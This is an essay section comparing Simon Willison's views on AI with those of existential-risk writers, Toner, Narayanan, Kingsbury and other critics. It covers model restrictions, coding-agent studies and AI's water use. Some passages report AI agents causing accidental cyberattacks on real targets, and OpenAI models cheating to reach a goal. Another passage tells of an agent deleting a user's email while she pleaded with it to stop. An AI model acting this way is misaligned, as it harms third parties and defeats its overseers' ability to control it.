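Willison does not object to every restriction. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. The company gave access only to selected partners through Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair important software first. It also promised $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

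In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), Willison acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but expected that the caution was warranted this time. One reason was a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, in which Anthropic's previous best model produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos did so 181 times. Another was that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had separately reported a flood of good AI-written security reports. Willison also looked up a flaw that Anthropic said had sat in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, found the recent repair, and confirmed that the code around it was that old. He called the delay in giving everyone else access "a reasonable trade-off".

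Willison supported withholding Mythos because criminals could use it against software that people rely on now. An existential-risk writer could support the same decision, and might add that it was good practice for withholding a more dangerous model. Willison was less impressed when the US government placed Fable 5 under export controls in June, three days after its release. He had the impression that officials had not understood how it differed from Mythos, which is less likely to refuse to turn a software flaw into an attack.

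Willison approved of Anthropic's restriction in April and condemned another in June. In April he could check a repair and read what maintainers were saying. In June Anthropic asked users to accept secretly worse answers because of something that might happen later, and its competitors were most affected. The secrecy would have bothered him whatever the reason, but the difference in evidence probably mattered too, and it marks a disagreement with existential-risk writers. If the danger is a system that nobody can correct, the kind of evidence that persuaded him in April might come too late.

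The two agendas came closest after the Hugging Face incident. Willison had been expecting an attacker to hijack an agent, but these agents caused the trouble while pursuing a goal their own developer had set. That is nearer to what existential-risk writers had been describing. More cases followed, and by October Willison had 20 posts under a tag he created for them, "accidental-cyberattacks". The posts involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, as well as tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. Thomas Larsen co-wrote two of the reports Willison covered in September. Larsen also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence and possibly to human extinction.

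The incidents do not all support the same conclusion. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue, so the model may have treated real companies as part of the exercise. Google said that its model stopped each time it worked out that the target was real. OpenAI's models are more troubling because they went to such lengths to cheat. In August Willison suggested that they did so because the incident happened during training, when a model learns to reach a goal by whatever steps work and developers have not yet added restraint. He admitted that he knew little about how such training works in practice, but his guess is close to the existential-risk writers' point about rewards and goals.

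Willison concludes that laboratories should watch their test environments closely and that the software industry "needs to up its security game". A writer focused on existential risk would accept both recommendations and ask whether they would still work on a much more capable system, a question Willison has not answered.

### Toner and Narayanan

Writers who dislike the term "AGI" may still worry about advanced AI. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, considers the term nearly useless but takes the risks seriously. In 2025 she pointed out that even people with supposedly long timelines now often expect human-level AI within a decade or two, which leaves little time to prepare. She therefore thinks the problem is urgent, without relying on the term or an exact date. Willison shares her impatience with the term but has not drawn her conclusion about the need to prepare for what comes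 next.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, sometimes agrees with Willison on practical questions but also argues about questions that Willison mostly does not address. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and predicted that its large effects would take decades. They argued that better methods take time to become useful products, and that organisations are slow to change how they work even when the products exist. They doubted that an intelligence explosion was imminent, and thought people could keep control of capable systems with familiar methods, such as monitoring them and giving them only the permissions they need.

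Willison's advice on prompt injection uses the last of those methods, since it takes a capability away from an agent. The incidents of 2026 suggested that laboratories apply such methods poorly, but several began with a badly configured test, which people know how to fix. The pace of research could challenge Narayanan's case more seriously than those incidents do. If agents took over most of the work at the leading laboratories and progress then accelerated sharply, he would have been wrong about something central to his case. Willison would have much less to retract, because he has never said that this won't happen.

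## How does he differ from critics who dismiss language models?

People who dismiss language models may mean that the models are not intelligent, that they are not useful, or that they do more harm than good. A critic can hold any one of these views without the others. Willison has largely agreed that LLMs are not intelligent in the way people are, but he rejects the claim that they are useless. Although he shares many of the complaints about harm, he doesn't conclude that people should stop using the models.

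Kyle Kingsbury (2026) discusses all three in *The Future of Everything is Lies, I Guess*, a series of essays that began in April. Kingsbury is a software engineer who tests databases for errors under the name Jepsen. He wants people to stop using LLMs, but he is less dismissive of what they can do than that suggests.

### Intelligence and the word "AI"

Kingsbury describes an LLM as an improvisation machine that continues any text it receives in a plausible way, true or not. One of his colleagues asked Claude about a photograph of snow on a barn roof. Claude answered with the differential equations for a sagging beam that sticks out over empty space, but the roof supported all of the snow. Kingsbury says no physicist would make this mistake. We can safely assume that a person who can handle the equations understands the picture, but we can't assume this about a model, so its best work encourages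 people to trust it where they shouldn't.

This is a good reason not to judge a model by its most impressive answer, but it is a weaker guide to how impressive the answers can get. Kingsbury wrote that anyone claiming expert-level intelligence for these systems was "pulling an enormous bong rip". By September, Willison was writing about an unreleased OpenAI model that had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. That is expert-level mathematics, although a model capable of it might still get the barn roof wrong.

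Willison disagreed with critics about whether to call language models "AI". In *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 January, Willison (2024) argued that people needed an agreed name for the technology and that "AI" was good enough. He had been writing "LLMs" or "generative AI" instead because he worried that "artificial intelligence" would make readers think of Data, the android in *Star Trek*. But most people didn't know what an LLM was, so he had to define it in every article. Academics had used "artificial intelligence" since a workshop at Dartmouth in 1956. The workshop's proposal was about getting machines to simulate features of intelligence, which Willison thought described current models well. He did not argue that the models were intelligent, and called "spicy autocomplete" a "pretty good analogy" for how many of them work.

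Some of the objections were about how people understand the term "AI". Jim Gardner pointed out that it means one thing to researchers and another to people who know only ChatGPT. Glyph Lefkowitz, a programmer, wrote that marketers and executives use the label because of that confusion, which leads investors to expect huge profits and users to expect the product to solve their problems. Willison added both remarks to his post. He agreed that trusting these systems with decisions that affect someone's life causes real harm, but he doubted that refusing to say "AI" would prevent it. Lefkowitz also admitted that avoiding the label was difficult for anyone in the industry, which matched Willison's experience.

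Other readers were angry about his tone. Willison had opened with an imaginary opponent, whom he labelled a strawman, and then wrote that the "not actually intelligent" argument was not "a helpful contribution to the discussion". People who had made that argument took this to mean that they had wasted their time.

Two days later, Willison (2024) called the remark "rude and unfair" and apologised in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence*. He accepted that there were many good arguments against the term and said his big mistake was implying that others should make the same choice as him. He stood by his own decision to give in to "the larger cultural momentum" and spend his time explaining what the systems can do. He also admitted that he had published a draft, which he had kept since May, despite doubts about how well it made its case.

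In the original post, Willison called the term "AGI" "vague and infuriatingly hard to define", but he also suggested telling people who had science fiction in mind that ChatGPT wasn't AGI, which he thought nobody could dispute. This only works while no popular definition of AGI fits a chatbot, and two years later he posted Robin Sloan's essay, which offers one that does. "AI" is easier to use because it names a field and a family of products, so Willison doesn't have to decide how intelligent any of them is. Calling a system AGI means saying that it has passed some threshold, and people still disagree about where the threshold lies.

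### Usefulness and credibility

A reasonable case against the usefulness of LLMs starts with the effort of checking their answers. Lefkowitz, who argues in *Programming Isn't Special* that programmers should resist AI as other artists do, makes this case in another essay on the same blog. Chatbots carry a small-print warning to check their answers but give users almost nothing to check them with. Skipping the check is the quickest way to save time. In programming, that leaves the checking to whoever reviews the code, and Willison complains about this too.

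Kingsbury's own trials of LLMs went badly. He once argued with ChatGPT for 45 minutes about putting white patches on the shoulders of a blue T-shirt. But the failures he describes from his own use mostly involve images, and he reports that engineers he trusts have watched coding agents solve complex problems in one attempt. At the end of the series, he writes that the models "do seem useful. I want to use them." He is therefore not an LLM skeptic in the narrow sense of someone who thinks the models are useless or nearly so. The technology journalist Nilay Patel comes closer to that view. In a podcast passage that Willison posted in November 2026, Patel says of AI products that "the benefits are not real".

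Willison thinks that critics who call language models useless harm their own cause. In December 2023 Simon Willison's Weblog (2023) quoted Danilo Campos, who warned that calling AI useless destroys a critic's credibility with everyone who has found it useful, and damages criticism of AI in general. Someone who has just had a chatbot repair a spreadsheet, for example, may then ignore the same critic's warning about stolen data. By January 2026 Willison was making the argument himself. He told people who still said that LLMs write useless code, "you're damaging your own credibility".

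This is an argument about persuasion, so it can't show the critics are wrong. It also depends on people being able to tell whether a tool has helped them. In a randomised trial that Joel Becker and colleagues published in 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools on code they knew well, yet believed the tools had sped them up.

Willison's argument about code is more direct. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) conceded that in 2023 it was "entirely correct" to say that LLMs write garbage code, and that this stayed true for most of 2024. He said the code got better in 2025, although he could forgive people who remained unconvinced, and predicted that its quality would become "impossible to deny" in 2026. He credited reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for reaching the right result. This suits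 programming because a computer can run and test code automatically.

His evidence was mainly his own work and that of other expert programmers he knew, many of whom had also almost stopped typing code by hand. The same newsletter quotes Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, who gave Claude Code a three-paragraph description of a problem teams there had been working on since the previous year. In an hour it produced something like what they had built. Dogan called it a toy version and said it wasn't perfect. Willison also collects reports from converts, such as the self-described skeptic Max Woolf, who began with simple programs that collected data about YouTube videos and moved on to much more ambitious projects.

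These people can judge code, so their reports are worth something, but they are not a random sample. A much broader study, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), gives Willison some support on quality. This census of 180 million code repositories found that projects reversed Claude Code's changes 32% less often than changes by people, but reversed those of another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often. For all three agents whose code quality it assessed, bug fixes followed AI-written changes less often than chance would predict. These results would be unlikely if all LLM code were junk. They don't prove that the better agents write better code than people do, because programmers may give agents easier jobs, and a bad change stays in place until someone notices it.

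Other findings suggest that the checking problem is real. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that many AI-written changes get no review, and cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human code. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), projects that took up a coding agent as their first AI tool made 36% more changes a month, while those that already used AI made only 3% more, an increase too small to distinguish from no change. In both groups the code became much more complex, by 35% and 43%. That study came out in January, so it provides little evidence about the models that had impressed Willison since November.

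It is less clear whether all this code is useful. In October Willison cited GitHub's figure of 220 million accepted code changes a month, triple the figure from less than a year earlier, and called it a stark representation of what agents had done. But *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes research by Demirer and colleagues in which developers who used AI coding tools increased their code changes more than their finished releases. The researchers also found more new applications in software marketplaces but no corresponding rise in total use. A critic could fairly say that the amount of code is growing faster than the amount of software people want.

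Marketplace figures leave out some of the benefit, since a small program that someone builds for one job at home never reaches an app store. Willison makes many such tools. Yet he has had similar doubts, and in May 2026 he asked what value there was in building a polished project in under an hour if he then abandoned it.

### Cars and cities

Kingsbury's argument that language models do harm doesn't depend on their being useless. He compares them to cars, which are fast but also brought sprawl, lead poisoning and many deaths, and left much of the United States hard to get around without one. He expects LLMs to change society as deeply. The models make it cheap to aim a sophisticated fraud or a campaign of harassment at a single person. As a volunteer moderator, he has had to look at AI-generated images of child abuse. He also worries about losing his home if a machine takes over his work.

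He advises people to stop using LLMs and to push employers and legislators to restrict them. He doesn't think this would halt the technology, but he thinks every day of delay would give people time to adapt. He adds, "And if I'm wrong, we can always build it later." This understates the downside of delay, which would also postpone whatever good the models would have done, and some people can't wait. Still, pointing out how well the models write code doesn't answer him, because he is worried about the harm they do.

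Willison shares more of this criticism than his enthusiasm might suggest. Willison (2026) has a tag for Kingsbury's writing. In July 2025 he posted Kingsbury's account of an apparent spam campaign in which an LLM wrote convincing applications to join a social media server. In April 2026 he posted a passage predicting that companies will employ "meat shields", people who take the blame when an AI system goes wrong. In November he added one about how LLMs make the usual signs of mature, trustworthy software easier to fake. He did not comment on any of them, but he tagged the posts about spam and fake maturity "ai-misuse".

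Kingsbury borrows from Willison too. He cites Willison's lethal trifecta but says it is really a "unifecta", because an LLM with dangerous powers can do damage without any attacker. His example is Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, whose agent deleted her email while she pleaded with it to stop. Kingsbury's rule against giving LLMs such powers is safer, but it would rule out most of what makes agents useful. Willison doesn't follow it. In January 2026 he admitted to being one of the many people who run coding agents with almost unlimited control of their computers.

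### The argument about water

Willison disagrees with critics when he thinks a complaint is factually wrong, and his clearest example is AI's water use. In October 2025, Willison (2025) posted figures from an article by Andy Masley. All the data centres in the United States used 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023, about 0.2% of the 132 billion gallons the country consumed daily. Most of the data centres' water supported the internet in general. AI's share was about as much as 25,000 Americans use in their daily lives, and by 2030 it might equal the use of 250,000, or 0.07% of the population. Making one T-shirt takes as much water as 1.3 million prompts.

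In *the ai water issue is fake*, Masley blames the alarm about AI's water use partly on large numbers quoted without context. AI's consumption looks tiny once you divide it by the hundreds of millions of people who use it. Willison made a similar comparison in July 2026, when he calculated that Google's 30 million gallons a day would irrigate 40 of the Coachella Valley's 120 golf courses.

The figures show that AI is not using up the country's water, but "fake" is too strong, because a national average is little guide to conditions in a town with a small reservoir and a large new data centre. By December 2025 Willison was using the milder "mostly overblown". He said the main problem with the water argument was that it distracted people from energy use, carbon emissions and noise.

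Willison has criticised AI companies over their environmental impact. In June 2025 he said that a Memphis data centre belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI should be the biggest environmental scandal in AI. xAI had run it for nearly a year on 35 methane turbines that it called temporary and had not fitted with pollution controls. When Anthropic described its work on its carbon footprint without giving figures, he wrote, "This is weak sauce. Show us the numbers!" Kingsbury complains that his electricity company has raised its rates and blames data centres. Willison has covered that problem too, including a Bloomberg finding that wholesale power prices near some data centres had risen by up to 267% in five years.

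### Does enthusiasm make things worse?

Some critics would say that a user like Willison does harm however careful he is. *Why I don't use generative AI* (2026) argues that even an honest disclosure that someone used an LLM is an endorsement. Readers see that their peers find LLMs useful, wonder whether they should try one, and adopt the tool without their peers' scruples. The essay calls this a "mass effect". *AI’s chicken sandwich problem* (2026) adds that calling AI "just a tool" doesn't resolve much when the rush to use it everywhere hands power to a few billionaires. Kingsbury finds his peers' enthusiasm "deeply alienating", but he seems tempted himself. He would like an LLM to write the code for some colour-changing lights, a job whose results he could check by hand, and he asks uneasily what the harm would be.

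The objection applies to Willison more than to almost anyone, because his blog ranked first among personal blogs on the programmers' forum Hacker News in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Willison's closest answer, *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, predates these essays. In it he says that he likes skeptics and that the technology deserves criticism for its environmental impact, its training data and its effect on jobs. But he thinks that dismissing the whole field as "environmentally catastrophic plagiarism machines" that keep making things up does people a disservice, however much truth there is in that description. In his view the tools have real value, people need help to find it and avoid the traps, and those who understand LLMs have "a duty to help everyone else figure it out". In September 2025 he quoted Anil Dash on his weblog, who agrees with virtually every common criticism of AI but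 says that competing to make the most scathing one has done nothing to slow adoption. When a critic complained in 2026 that Willison goes easy on the AI labs, Willison pointed to his many posts on prompt injection, in which he faults both the technology and the companies selling it.

His answer is persuasive for people who would use LLMs anyway, because they are better off knowing about the lethal trifecta. It doesn't account for people who start using them because Willison makes them look useful. His blog probably makes the average user safer and also increases the number of users, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.
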